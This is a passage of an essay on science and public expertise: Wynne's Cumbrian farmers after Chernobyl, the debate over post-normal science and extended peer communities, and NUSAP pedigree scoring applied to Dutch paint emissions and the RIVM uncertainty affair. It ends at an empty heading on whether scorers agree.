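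The deficit model fits the Cumbrian farmers poorly. They understood the advice, and some lost money by following it. They also saw how scientists and inspectors produced the official figures. One farmer described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the test, but only three failed when the inspector measured them again. Kahan's survey on climate change also counts against the deficit model, but its respondents seemed to be defending their group's beliefs, whereas the farmers were mostly judging the experts by their record.

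People sometimes lack information that would change their minds. Wearne noted that many people wrongly took the caesium limit as the boundary between safe and unsafe meat. Correcting this mistake could reassure a shopper, but it would not have helped a farmer who had run out of grass.

People listen to experts they trust, and Wynne thought this trust depends on people's relationships and on how they see themselves. The farmers saw themselves as specialists, and the official advice implied that they were not. Scientists treated farms as interchangeable by using average figures for large areas, although conditions varied within a single valley. One farmer complained that they thought "a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe". The scientists also assumed, by announcing a confident timetable, that farmers could not cope with uncertainty, although hill farmers adapt every year to things they cannot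 control. The scientists' advice could depend on these assumptions without their consciously holding them.

Identity also helps explain why the farmers rarely voiced their suspicions of Sellafield in public, since they had relatives, friends and neighbours who worked there. But it is hard to tell how much identity contributed to their anger, because losing money to bad forecasts was reason enough to be angry. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, doubted that identity added much to a story of confused advice and ignored warnings.

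Wynne wanted scientific institutions to admit the limits of their knowledge and accept criticism from people outside the specialism, an idea close to Funtowicz and Ravetz's "extended peer community". British officials did later consult the public more often, partly to regain its trust. In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, Wynne (2006) asked whether these officials were "hitting the notes, but missing the music". He thought they still saw the problem as the public's, but now attributed it to a lack of trust instead of a lack of knowledge.

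### Lay people or uncertified experts?

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, did not dispute that the farmers knew something useful, and Collins retold their story with Trevor Pinch in *The science of the lambs*. But in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) called "lay expertise" an oxymoron. A layperson is by definition not an expert, so the phrase suggests that anybody might be one. Collins and Evans preferred to call people like the farmers "experience-based experts", who lack certificates and belong to small specialist groups. On this view, a Cumbrian shopkeeper has no more expertise about fell sheep than a Londoner.

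Collins and Evans's title refers to a simplified history of the field. In the first wave, in the 1950s and 1960s, scholars took the authority of scientists for granted. In the second, constructivists showed that scientists need more than experiments and theories to reach agreement, and that people without formal qualifications can have useful expertise. Collins and Evans thought the second wave justified letting more people take part in technical decisions but gave no basis for limiting who could. They wanted a third wave to find those limits. Their concern that sociologists could no longer tell experts from non-experts returned in the later argument about post-truth politics.

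They began with two types of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field and add to it. People with interactional expertise can discuss the work fluently with those who do it but cannot do it themselves. Collins, for example, spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists and learned to talk about their subject much as they did, but he could not run a detector. In Cumbria, the scientists and the farmers both had contributory expertise, in different subjects. The scientists did not know enough about hill farming to see why the farmers' objection to a fence mattered. Someone who could talk to both groups might have saved the bentonite trial.

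Wynne (2003), in *Seasick on the Third Wave*, replied that Collins and Evans reduced public issues to factual questions and then asked who was qualified to answer them. People may also disagree about which question to ask. The ministry wanted to know when lamb would fall below the limit, while the farmers wanted to know how to get a flock through the summer. Wynne (2008) later asked whether such disputes are about knowledge at all, or about people's concerns and what an issue means to them.

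Jasanoff (2003) objected in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* that courts, agencies and political traditions help determine who counts as an expert, so sociologists cannot simply pick out the real ones. She also thought citizens, with or without special knowledge, should take part in technical decisions for democratic reasons, such as holding experts to account.

Much of this disagreement disappears if one separates two reasons for listening to someone. The farmers deserved a hearing on the bentonite trial because they knew about sheep. They deserved one on compensation because the ban threatened their livelihoods, however little they knew. Collins and Evans wanted to keep expertise and political rights apart in this way. Wynne and Jasanoff are right that somebody has to choose the question before anyone can say who the experts on it are. But once researchers have decided to test bentonite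 on fenced sheep, some people know more than others about what will happen, and Wynne's use of the case depends on this difference in knowledge.

### How much can one case show?

Other researchers have reported similar cases. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* describes a literature in which local knowledge has often proved more sensitive to local conditions than expert accounts, but notes that this literature consists mainly of case studies. Scholars who study conflicts between experts and residents are likely to pick ones in which the experts made mistakes, and have little reason to write about farms where the official advice worked. The cases therefore show that local people can know better than experts, but not how often this happens.

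Wynne's comparison between farmers and scientists is also uneven. Durant (2008) argued that Wynne's work treats lay people as able to reflect on their own position but denies that ability to experts. In Cumbria, Wynne relied heavily on what farmers told him in private but on what government scientists said in public. He acknowledged that the scientists might have had private doubts. The farmers hid their own doubts from journalists, so a researcher who had only their public statements might have thought them just as unreflective.

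The farmers were right about what happened to grass and sheep when they moved a flock or delayed a sale, which they had seen all their lives. They had no comparable experience of isotopes or soil chemistry, and on those subjects they were partly right or had nothing to say. This suggests that policymakers should consult people with long practical experience about the conditions in which a policy has to work. It gives much less reason to expect special knowledge from people who merely live near a hazard.

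Events after Wynne's interviews support a modest version of his argument. According to Nisbet, who took part in some of the later research, farmers helped the monitoring teams and discussed the readings with them. The farmers came to trust scientists from the nearby Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, who lived in the area and were open about uncertainty, but never regained their trust in central government. In 1997 radiation specialists consulted farmers and others about alternatives to monitoring, such as dosing sheep with Prussian blue, a pigment that reduces how much caesium they absorb. Those consulted rejected many of the proposals, partly because treatment might spoil upland lamb's image as an organic product, and the monitoring continued.

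The controls ended 15 years later, after caesium levels had fallen and the Food Standards Agency had begun to estimate consumers' radiation doses. Some farmers, mostly in Wales, opposed lifting them. They accepted that the lamb was safe but feared that shoppers would not. The agency reported no negative comments from consumers, even after national television covered the plan.

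## What kind of science suits urgent decisions with uncertain facts?

The Cumbrian farmers warned the researchers that fences would ruin the bentonite trial, but nobody was obliged to listen. A year after Wynne published the case, in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz (1993) proposed giving people like the farmers a regular part in judging scientific work. They used the term post-normal science for the kind of inquiry that suits issues where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". They rejected the linear model because they thought it misleading to imagine that true facts simply determine the right policy.

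The name "post-normal science" refers to the work of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "normal science" for what most scientists do most of the time, which is to solve puzzles within a framework they do not question. Occasionally, the puzzles they cannot solve accumulate, and a revolution replaces the framework. Funtowicz and Ravetz borrowed the idea of normal science but not that of revolution. They called a situation "post-normal" when puzzle-solving cannot settle the matter, however well scientists do it. They were also more critical of normal science than Kuhn, calling it "anti-intellectual", whereas he thought that science advances because researchers take so much for granted.

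### Two axes and three zones

Funtowicz and Ravetz explained the idea with a diagram. The horizontal axis is system uncertainty, or how far people are from understanding and managing the system. The vertical axis is decision stakes, which cover the costs, benefits and value commitments of everyone involved. Two arcs run from one axis to the other and divide the space into three bands around the corner where both are low. An issue therefore falls in the outermost band if either its uncertainty or its stakes are high.

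| Zone | Uncertainty | Stakes | Who judges the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied science | Standard techniques can handle it | Small, with a simple purpose | Specialists and users of the results |
| Professional consultancy | Someone must judge how reliable the theories and data are | Larger, for a client with complex aims | Colleagues and clients |
| Post-normal science | People may not know what they are missing, or whose claims should count | Conflicting aims | Everyone with a stake |

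Measuring the average level of a toxic substance in a town's air is applied science. Technicians calibrate the instruments and use standard statistics. A hazard analysis of a chemical plant is professional consultancy. Funtowicz and Ravetz would not expect two safety engineers to produce the same analysis, just as they would not think a patient insults a doctor by asking for a second opinion.

Funtowicz and Ravetz's example of a post-normal problem is preparing for a rise in sea level. Forecasts depend on future emissions and on how the climate and the sea will respond, all of which are uncertain. But rebuilding or moving a coastal city takes so long that governments have to start before they know how high the water will rise. Whether people accept the sacrifices will depend largely on what they value, so Funtowicz and Ravetz called the facts in such cases "soft" and the values "hard". The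 planners still need tide gauges and engineers, because post-normal science includes the work of applied science and professional consultancy.

A problem can move between zones because the stakes rise, even if the instruments stay equally accurate. An average reading for the town's air can hide short peaks, or harm to people who are unusually sensitive. Suppose residents ask for the detailed data and the company that paid for the measurements refuses. Lawyers, journalists and pressure groups then join in, and the dispute becomes one about citizens' right to know.

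Funtowicz and Ravetz cite lead in petrol as a case in which people eventually agreed that the danger was unacceptable although the evidence was inconclusive. In the United States, the EPA ordered the first reductions in 1973, when scientists still disagreed about how much of the lead in people's blood came from petrol. A national health survey then found that average blood lead fell by about 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in the lead used in petrol. By 1985 the EPA could estimate the benefits of a much deeper cut with fairly standard methods. Ordinary research therefore did more to end this dispute than Funtowicz and Ravetz's brief account suggests.

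### Quality in place of truth

In the post-normal zone, scientists aim for quality, which roughly means that the information is good enough for its intended use. People have to act on a forecast for 2100 before they can know whether it was right, but they can check how it was made. Funtowicz and Ravetz list four things to examine: the process, the product, the persons and the purpose. For a sea-level forecast, this means asking how the modellers chose their assumptions, whether the result covers the coast and the years that planners care about, who employs the modellers, and what decision the forecast is meant to serve. Funtowicz and Ravetz also devised NUSAP, a notation for showing how well founded a number is.

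Ravetz later put the point about truth more strongly. In an essay that the American climate scientist Curry (2011) recommended to her readers in *Lisbon Workshop on Reconciliation. Part VII*, he asked what could replace the ideal of truth, since scientists' own experience shows them that it is not a realistic goal. But quality cannot replace truth completely. People prefer a large random sample to a handful of anecdotes because it is more likely to give the right answer.

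Funtowicz and Ravetz also underestimated how much could be tested. They called the computer models used in policy "essentially untestable", but many climate projections have since been tested. NeuroLogica Blog's *Is Climate Science “Post Normal” Science* (2025) cites a review which found that models published since 1973 had generally predicted later warming well, especially after allowing for differences between expected and actual emissions.

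### The extended peer community at work

In ordinary peer review, specialists check the work of other specialists. An extended peer community also includes people who have a stake in the issue, such as residents, patients, carers, campaigners and journalists. Funtowicz and Ravetz invite them to ask whether the data fit local conditions, whether the researchers are studying the right problem and whether an official reassurance is credible, but not to overrule a chemist about chemistry. Participants may also contribute "extended facts", which include anecdotes, informal surveys and leaked official documents.

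Some extended peers do research themselves. Funtowicz and Ravetz cite the sociologist Phil Brown's study of Woburn, Massachusetts, where the state closed two wells in 1979 after finding industrial solvents in them. Anne Anderson, whose son had leukaemia, had long suspected the water and had been looking for other sick children. Residents later worked with biostatisticians at Harvard, who trained more than 200 volunteers to survey over 5,000 households by telephone. The Harvard team found that children with leukaemia had received more water from the two wells than other children. Some epidemiologists criticised the Harvard study, partly because people who already blamed the wells might report illness differently. A later state study linked leukaemia to the water that mothers drank during pregnancy, but it had only 19 cases and its estimate was very imprecise. The residents had identified a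 question worth investigating, but specialists were needed to judge the strength of the evidence.

A more recent study of industrial pollution and disease in the Serchio valley in Tuscany set out to apply the idea of an extended peer community. *Post-normal science 30 years on* (Kovacic and Biggeri, 2023) describes the study, on which Biggeri had worked. Residents formed a committee that helped the researchers deal with the local administration, and they set up out-patient clinics when Covid-19 restrictions interfered. The researchers had to get ethical clearance extended to the citizens, because the existing rules for handling biological samples provided only for medical experts. The participants also discussed what the possible results would mean for policy before the study was finished. Many residents suspected that local institutions would otherwise bend the results to fit decisions already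 made.

That last step is worth copying elsewhere because it makes an unwelcome result harder to reinterpret. But these achievements in cooperation do not show that the study measured disease more accurately than an ordinary one would have.

Government agencies have moved more slowly. *Post-normal science in practice at the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency* (Petersen, Cath and colleagues, 2011) describes how the Dutch agency responded to a 1999 scandal over its handling of uncertainty. In 2003 it introduced guidance on assessing and communicating uncertainty, with advice from the founders of post-normal science, and in 2007 it added guidance on involving stakeholders. Petersen and colleagues, some of whom were insiders, found the agency more open to other ways of working but thought post-normal practice was still at an early stage.

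Taking part in a discussion does not give people equal power. Kovacic and Biggeri report Strumińska-Kutra and Scholl's view that post-normal science lacks good ways to detect and deal with differences in power. A company with its own laboratory and a tenant with a day off work may both be extended peers, but a meeting between them can simply make the company's view look more democratic.

### The pandemic as a test

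Covid-19 seemed to fit the 1993 description exactly. Funtowicz, Ravetz and several colleagues argued this in a March 2020 essay, and Kovacic and Biggeri call the pandemic a "textbook example". Governments closed schools and borders before anyone knew how the virus mainly spread, and their scientific advisers disagreed. In *Post-normal science in the time of COVID-19*, Ravetz told an interviewer, Matt, that post-normal ideas had moved from the margins almost into the mainstream.

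Patients contributed much as the theory predicts. In spring 2020, people whose symptoms had lasted for months found each other online and named their condition "long Covid". One group of patients surveyed 640 others that May, when many doctors still expected mild cases to clear up within two weeks. Funtowicz and Ravetz had given a similar example, Lyme disease, in which residents of a Connecticut town noticed a pattern of illness before doctors identified the infection.

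Ordinary science could answer other urgent questions about Covid-19. In March 2020 British researchers began RECOVERY, a large randomised trial of treatments for hospital patients. By June they had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and that hydroxychloroquine, which several politicians had promoted, did not help. Involving more stakeholders would not have improved these findings. Deciding how long to keep schools closed was different, because it meant weighing children's education against the risk to older relatives, and nobody could run a comparable trial in time. Placing particular questions in the diagram is therefore more useful than calling a whole pandemic post-normal.

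Kovacic and Biggeri also noted that living through post-normal conditions may not make people want post-normal science. Many people had hoped scientists would spare them difficult decisions, and their disappointment may leave them longing for an idealised science that removes uncertainty.

### Who decides which zone a problem is in?

Funtowicz and Ravetz gave no units for either axis. They thought it enough that people could in principle identify the main uncertainties and stakes. This lets interested parties influence how an issue is classified. A company facing regulation can insist that the science is too uncertain for experts to judge, and a campaign can raise the stakes of a routine measurement. *Where now for post-normal science?* (Turnpenny, Jones and Lorenzoni, 2011) found that people had understood the concept in very different ways, and that some treated it as a cure-all for a lack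 of democracy.

The diagram also does not quite match the four-part description. For example, engineers can predict fairly exactly which houses a new reservoir will flood, but the residents' objections place the plan in the outer band even though the main facts are fairly certain. Funtowicz and Ravetz called the diagram a heuristic tool for choosing an approach, and it works well enough for that. But it cannot settle an argument between an expert who thinks a problem is routine and a resident who thinks it is not.

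### Quality control or negotiation?

Some critics accept that the public should have a say but deny that this makes a new kind of science. The German sociologist Peter Weingart argued in 1997 that writers on post-normal science and similar ideas had generalised from a small, policy-related part of research, and had not shown that the standards for judging knowledge had changed. Anna Wesselink and Robert Hoppe asked in 2011 what problem post-normal science was supposed to solve. They valued it as a way of doing environmental research, but thought its advocates had no adequate theory of politics. When people want incompatible things, someone has to bargain, vote or rule, and calling this quality assurance hides the political conflict.

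Funtowicz and Ravetz insisted in 1993 that post-normal science was "not merely politics or public participation". They wanted more critics because scientists make worse mistakes without them. This argument works well where the critics know something relevant, such as where a factory discharges its waste at night. It works less well where they are judging purposes, which Funtowicz and Ravetz also counted as part of quality. A resident who says that the sampling missed the discharge is checking the science, while one who says that the factory's jobs are worth the pollution is stating a preference. Residents can raise both points at a meeting, but the report should separate them so that readers can tell a flaw in the evidence from an objection to the policy.

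One of their own examples shows the danger. They suggested that complementary medicine could in many ways be a model for post-normal science, and noted approvingly that it was growing steadily. Patients are good judges of whether a practitioner listens to them, but many treatments that patients like have done no better than a placebo in trials.

### From evidence-based to robust policy

Andrea Saltelli and Mario Giampietro used post-normal science to criticise evidence-based policy in *The fallacy of evidence based policy* (2015). Anne Glover, a former chief scientific adviser to the president of the European Commission, had complained that officials too often look for evidence to fit a policy they have already chosen. She wanted evidence gathering to be kept more separate from politics. Saltelli and Giampietro thought this would not fix the main fault, because analysts have to simplify a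 problem before they can calculate anything, and their choice of what to leave out can determine the answer.

They proposed checking whether a policy passes three tests, instead of looking for the best policy within one simplified picture. The policy must be feasible, meaning compatible with processes outside human control; viable, given the economy and technology available; and desirable to people with different values. A plan to heat a country's homes with wood, for instance, would fail the first test if the forests grew too slowly, the second if nobody could afford the boilers, and the third if most people would rather keep the forests. This gives scientists a definite job, because they can rule out unworkable plans without having to say which of the remaining plans is right.

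Their main example of harm from evidence-based policy is less convincing. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth suffers when public debt exceeds 90 per cent of a country's annual output, and supporters of austerity used the figure. A graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, trying to reproduce the result for a course, then found a spreadsheet error and other problems in the calculation. The case supports publishing data and checking calculations, which defenders of evidence-based policy would also want.

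### Ravetz and the climate sceptics

In November 2009 someone released more than a thousand emails taken from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. Sceptics called the affair "Climategate" and accused the researchers of manipulating data. Ravetz discussed it in *Climategate* (2010), written the following February for Watts Up With That, a blog popular with sceptics. He described the leading advocates of action on global warming as practising "evangelical science". In NUSAP's *Special Issue on Post Normal Science, Futures, March 2011* (2011), he summarised his argument that the researchers had been doing normal science when they should have been coping with uncertainty, and that the extended peer community had gained power on critical blogs.

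Few of the sceptics were grateful, and some already blamed post-normal science for corrupting climate research by denying truth. Delingpole (2010), in *‘Post-normal science’ is perfect for climate demagogues*, declared that it was not science at all. According to Curry (2012), in *Special issue on postnormal climate science*, Ravetz responded by distinguishing post-normal situations from post-normal practice. The distinction helped because a scientist can work on an urgent and disputed problem without giving up ordinary methods. In the same 2012 essay, Ravetz wrote that climate science seemed to be "going down with a whimper", but researchers later narrowed the range for climate sensitivity and independently confirmed the warming shown by thermometers.

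The bloggers had a point about secrecy, though that did not make them right about the climate. An inquiry led by Muir Russell in 2010 found no reason to doubt the researchers' honesty, but criticised them for repeatedly not being open enough with their critics.

Funtowicz and Ravetz anticipated this difficulty. In 1993 they asked whether people who ignore any evidence against their case are legitimate members of an extended peer community. They answered only that traditional science had always had such members, and that a shared commitment to integrity had kept up its standards. Ravetz returned to the problem in a text published by InSIS, an Oxford research institute, asking how post-normal science would distinguish good citizens doing real science from "bad populists" doing pseudo-science. He recalled a student's point that quality is much harder to maintain among people in conflict than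 among like-minded academics. Kovacic and Biggeri reply that uncertainty is no excuse for sloppy work and that post-normal science "is not the science of post-truth". Its founders clearly intended that, but the chair of a meeting still needs a way to decide whose claims to set aside. It would be more practical to admit anyone and judge each claim by whether its author shows the data and corrects mistakes.

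### Facts first, values first or both together?

In January 2011 Ravetz and Angela Pereira held a workshop in Lisbon to reconcile the two sides of the climate debate, funded by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The blogger Rabett (2011) published the invitation, which proposed discussing medieval temperatures, ice, climate sensitivity and temperature data while trying to "stay off the policy issues". The NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt declined, replying that the real conflict was over what to do about emissions, that the scientific disputes were a proxy for political ones, and that the organisers would do better to look for policies with benefits both sides wanted, such as cleaner air. *New Scientist* wrongly reported that he had refused because the science was settled.

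Curry (2011), in *Lisbon Workshop on Reconciliation*, found the discussions friendly, but the participants did not try to resolve any specific scientific dispute. They considered a joint statement, but she and others objected to it. Outside the workshop, DeSmog's *New Scientist Weasels Out of Apology* called the event a "denier fest", and Kloor, in *Watts Readers to Climate Reconciliation*, reported that most readers of Watts's sceptical blog also rejected reconciliation.

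The invitation followed the linear model by putting facts first and policy later, although Ravetz had argued since 1993 that nobody could realistically separate facts from values in such disputes. Schmidt's reply was much closer to Sarewitz's "quiet period", which puts the argument about values first. In the 1993 version of post-normal science, scientists and everyone else discuss the issue together from the start.

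Which order works better depends on the dispute. People on a low-lying coast need scientists to estimate roughly how far the sea may rise before they can decide whether to build a wall or move. But another safety study would do little for the many Europeans whose objections to GM food went beyond safety.

Sarewitz's excess of objectivity is also a problem for post-normal science, because extended facts give each side even more to choose from. Funtowicz and Ravetz trusted that open debate would eventually clarify positions and bring a resolution, as they thought it had with lead in gasoline. In the United States, though, debate did not persuade the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, and it sued to stop the required reductions. These went ahead after a federal appeals court ruled five to four in 1976 that the EPA could act on a significant risk without proof of actual harm.

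## How can the quality of an uncertain number be judged?

Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted residents, officials and journalists to help judge the quality of scientific information, but a single figure gives an outsider very little to judge. In their 1990 book *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*, they proposed NUSAP, a notation that records how people arrived at a number as well as how precise it is. The name stands for its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree.

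A Dutch estimate of emissions from paint shows what each part adds. Paint gives off volatile organic compounds (VOCs), mostly solvents that evaporate as it dries and help to form smog. Van der Sluijs, Risbey and Ravetz (2005) examined the official figure in *Uncertainty Assessment of VOC Emissions from Paint in the Netherlands*. Van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues set out the main results in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*. Ravetz worked on both papers, so both demonstrations come from people who already favoured the method.

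The numeral is 52 and the unit is kilotonnes of VOCs a year. Writing 52.37 would suggest that someone had measured the emissions to the nearest ten tonnes. The spread is the error range, here plus or minus 15 per cent, or about 44 to 60 kilotonnes. The researchers asked experts how far each input to the calculation might be off, then used a computer to recalculate the total many times with randomly drawn values for all the inputs. In 95 per cent of the runs, the total fell within this range.

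The assessment is an expert's overall judgement of how reliable the number is. It may be a confidence level, such as 95 per cent, or a word such as "optimistic". The pedigree is a graded account of how people produced the number, including what they measured, how they measured it and whether anyone checked it.

### Why the error range is not enough

A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too heavy will give almost the same wrong weight ten times in a row. Models have the same problem, because varying the inputs shows how much the answer depends on them but cannot reveal a process that the modellers left out.

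The narrow early estimates of water flow at Yucca Mountain, for example, relied on a mistaken theory about cracks in the rock. When researchers corrected the theory, the spread of the estimates grew, but their pedigree improved.

### Scoring a pedigree

Experts score a pedigree with a matrix, which describes what each score from 0 to 4 means for each criterion. The criteria vary with the kind of claim. For the paint estimate, the researchers used these four:

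| Score | Proxy: how close is the thing measured to the thing wanted? | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exactly the same | Many direct measurements | Best practice | Checked against independent measurements of the same thing |
| 3 | Good fit | A few direct measurements | Reliable and widely accepted | Checked against independent measurements of something closely related |
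| 2 | Well correlated | Derived from a model or other data | Acceptable, but experts partly disagree | Checked against measurements that are not independent |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guess | Preliminary, reliability unknown | Weak or indirect check |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No visible rigour | No check |

Analysts calculated the 52 kilotonnes, which nobody had measured directly, from paint producers' sales to five sectors, the country's paint imports, the solvent content of those imports, and the amount of thinner people added when using paint. The experts scored 12 of these inputs.

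One input was the average VOC content of imported paint, which the experts scored as follows:

- Proxy, 1. The import statistics gave one total for all kinds of paint, so analysts had to assume an average, which may be far from the solvent content of the paint that actually arrived.
- Empirical basis, 2. This is the score for a figure that analysts derive from other data without measuring the paint itself.
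- Method, 1.5. The experts placed it between a preliminary method and one that is acceptable but disputed.
- Validation, 0. There was no check on the assumed percentage.

The average is (1 + 2 + 1.5 + 0) ÷ 4, or 1.125. Dividing this by the maximum score of 4 gives a "strength" of 0.28, which the researchers rounded to 0.3. The table compares it with three other inputs.

| Input | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Strength |
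|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of imported paint | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| VOC content of imported paint | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Sales of ship paint | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Thinner used by do-it-yourself painters | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

To find the emissions from imported paint, analysts had to multiply its amount, one of the best-founded numbers in the calculation, by its VOC content, one of the worst. The full entry for the total would then look something like this, with the experts' scores condensed into a phrase for the assessment:

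| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 52 |
| Unit | Kilotonnes of VOCs from paint in the Netherlands, 1998 |
| Spread | ±15% (95% of calculated results) |
| Assessment | Fairly reliable on sales, poor on thinner and on the content of imports |
| Pedigree | Strength of 0.25 to 0.8, depending on the input |

To give the total a single pedigree score, analysts would need a rule for combining the scores of its inputs. Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992) proposed such rules so that analysts could carry the scores through a calculation alongside the numbers.

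### The danger zone

A poorly founded number does little harm if the result hardly depends on it. The diagnostic diagram therefore plots each input's strength against its influence, which is the share of the result's uncertainty that the input accounts for. Inputs that are both weak and influential fall in the danger zone. An influential but strong input is less worrying, because its spread probably reflects real variation. More research may not reduce that variation, but the stated range at least describes it properly.

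In the paint study, the VOC content of imported paint was the most problematic input. The researchers also had doubts about the thinner used in industry, possible double counting between import and sales figures, and imports too small for the statistics to record. An agency that could fund one more study would therefore do better to test imported paint than to refine its sales figures.

Van der Sluijs and colleagues also applied the diagram to TIMER, a Dutch energy model with about 300 variables that contributed to the IPCC's emissions scenarios. They first tested which variables most affected projected carbon dioxide emissions, then had 19 experts discuss the pedigree of 39 of them. Three came close to the danger zone: population, the changing mix of industries in an economy, and how fast energy efficiency improves without a rise in prices.

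The TIMER study also exposed a weakness in the diagram. Researchers measure an input's influence by running the model, but the model may misrepresent a poorly understood process. An input describing that process can then appear unimportant when a better model would show that it matters a great deal. Van der Sluijs and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suspected that it affected a variable describing how nuclear fuel becomes scarcer. A weak input outside the danger zone may therefore still deserve attention.

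### The De Kwaadsteniet affair

Some of this work responded to public criticism of the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM). On 20 January 1999 Hans de Kwaadsteniet, a senior statistician at RIVM, criticised the institute in the newspaper *Trouw*. The front-page headline was "Environmental Institute Lies and Deceives". According to Petersen (2006), in *Simulation Uncertainty and the Challenge of Postnormal Science*, De Kwaadsteniet had spent years trying to persuade his superiors that they relied too heavily on computer models. His specific complaint was that RIVM's yearly State of the Environment report suggested too much accuracy and included too many model results that nobody had rigorously compared with observations.

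RIVM immediately suspended De Kwaadsteniet. Its environment director, Klaas van Egmond, replied that measurements alone cannot link pollution to its sources, and that politicians often have to act on incomplete knowledge. Both points are right, but neither justifies overstating accuracy. The paint study gives De Kwaadsteniet's complaint some support, because eight of its 12 inputs scored 0 for validation. The scoring method came from *A protocol for assessment of uncertainty and strength of emissions data*, which Risbey, van der Sluijs and Ravetz wrote in 2001 for the emissions figures in the same yearly report.

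The affair reached parliament within days. In a debate on 9 March in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, members of six parties asked for either an independent auditor or RIVM's supervisory committee to accompany each yearly report with a public statement on its methods, the testing of its models and its margins of error. Jan Pronk, the environment minister, preferred the committee, since he already regarded RIVM as the government's auditor and thought that auditing the auditor could go on forever. He also conceded that tight budgets favour calculating over measuring. A Green member warned that second opinions would bring more uncertainty into politics, and that parliament would still have to decide. A Socialist member said that a court had ordered RIVM to take De Kwaadsteniet back, and that the new contract RIVM offered him included a duty of silence.

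RIVM's environmental branch, which later became a separate agency, released its guidance on uncertainty in December 2002. The guidance covers six parts of an assessment:

1. framing the problem;
2. involving the people affected, as well as experts;
3. choosing indicators;
4. appraising the available knowledge;
5. mapping and assessing the uncertainties;
6. reporting them.

Analysts usually think about uncertainty only in the last two. But if they choose a yearly average as the indicator for air pollution, for example, readers can't learn about a dangerous afternoon in July from any error range around that average. The guidance offers NUSAP as one of the tools staff can choose from.

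Petersen, who worked at the agency and helped to write the guidance, saw modellers thinking more carefully about their choices and uncertainty getting more attention in reports. He expected the agency to be less vulnerable to another such affair. That now looks optimistic, at least for RIVM. Melkvee's *‘RIVM werkt te goeder trouw, maar modellen tonen te grote afwijking’*, written for dairy farmers, covers a later dispute over ammonia pollution in which three critics told parliament that RIVM's models were too inaccurate. They also called the measurements subjective, because RIVM's staff had to decide which readings were plausible. The extra measuring that De Kwaadsteniet had wanted therefore gave later critics something else to question.

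### Sensitivity auditing

Modellers commonly use sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a result changes when they vary its inputs. In *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) argued that they often do this badly, by changing one input at a time. They compared this to testing a scaffold made of several ladders by shaking each ladder separately. But even a perfect sensitivity analysis covers only the inputs that someone has thought to vary. They therefore proposed sensitivity auditing, which extends the check to the purpose of the model and the assumptions behind it. It has seven rules:

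1. Check whether anyone is using the model to impress or confuse people, as priests and lawyers once used Latin.
2. Hunt for assumptions, including unstated ones.
3. Look for "garbage in, garbage out", especially where modellers have understated the uncertainty in the inputs to keep the output from becoming useless.
4. Find the sensitive assumptions before publication, because critics will look for them afterwards.
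5. Make the model open to inspection.
6. Do the right sums, which means checking that the model addresses the right problem.
7. Concentrate on the main question, and vary all the uncertain assumptions together.

A Dutch study of power lines shows how researchers can look for the assumptions behind a number. In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands reported a fairly consistent association between living near overhead lines and childhood leukaemia. The government asked RIVM how many cases the lines would cause if the association were causal, and RIVM estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, out of about 110 nationwide. Researchers later found 35 assumptions behind this figure, some of which RIVM had not stated. The assumptions that probably mattered most also had the lowest pedigree. Several came from epidemiological studies whose results RIVM had used, so an audit of RIVM's own calculations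 would have missed them.

The most influential assumption was that power lines cause leukaemia at all. It came from the government's question, not from RIVM. But it is easily forgotten when someone quotes "half a case a year", and an error range of 0.4 to 0.5 makes this worse by suggesting that scientists know the number almost exactly.

Auditors can also doubt too readily. Saltelli and colleagues used the UN's estimates of AIDS deaths in South Africa as another example of a poorly founded model. They had good reason to question one estimate for 1999, which would have meant that AIDS caused two-thirds of all deaths in the country. But they also suggested that the epidemic might be less advanced than the UN had assumed. Their source for this, a popular book that relied on a newspaper article, would not have scored well on a pedigree matrix. South African deaths from AIDS in fact kept rising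 until the mid-2000s.

### The IPCC's vocabulary

The IPCC uses words to deal with the same problem. In its 2001 report, "likely" meant a probability of 66 to 90 per cent, and the authors used it for the conclusion that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming over the previous 50 years. Petersen points out that this conclusion also depended on how much the authors trusted climate models. They had no standard terms for that judgement, so outsiders could hardly see it.

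The IPCC's 2010 guidance gave authors two scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the evidence and expert agreement. Likelihood expresses a probability, and authors add it when they can estimate one. "Likely" now means at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. The 2021 report gave a very likely range of 2 to 5°C for climate sensitivity, with high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper one. The confidence ratings show that the evidence against very high values is weaker, which the range alone would not show.

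Likelihood therefore serves much the same purpose as NUSAP's spread, and confidence resembles a pedigree condensed into one word. A minister can take in "medium confidence" at a glance, but not 12 inputs with four scores each. However, the rating does not show which part of the evidence is weak. Confidence also rises with agreement, and experts can agree because they share a mistake, as many of the modellers at Yucca Mountain did. A pedigree matrix with a validation column at least prompts people to ask whether anyone has checked the result independently.

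Readers can misinterpret the words the IPCC uses for probability. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, readers tended to take "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intended, even when they could consult its definitions. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced this error.

### Do scorers agree?

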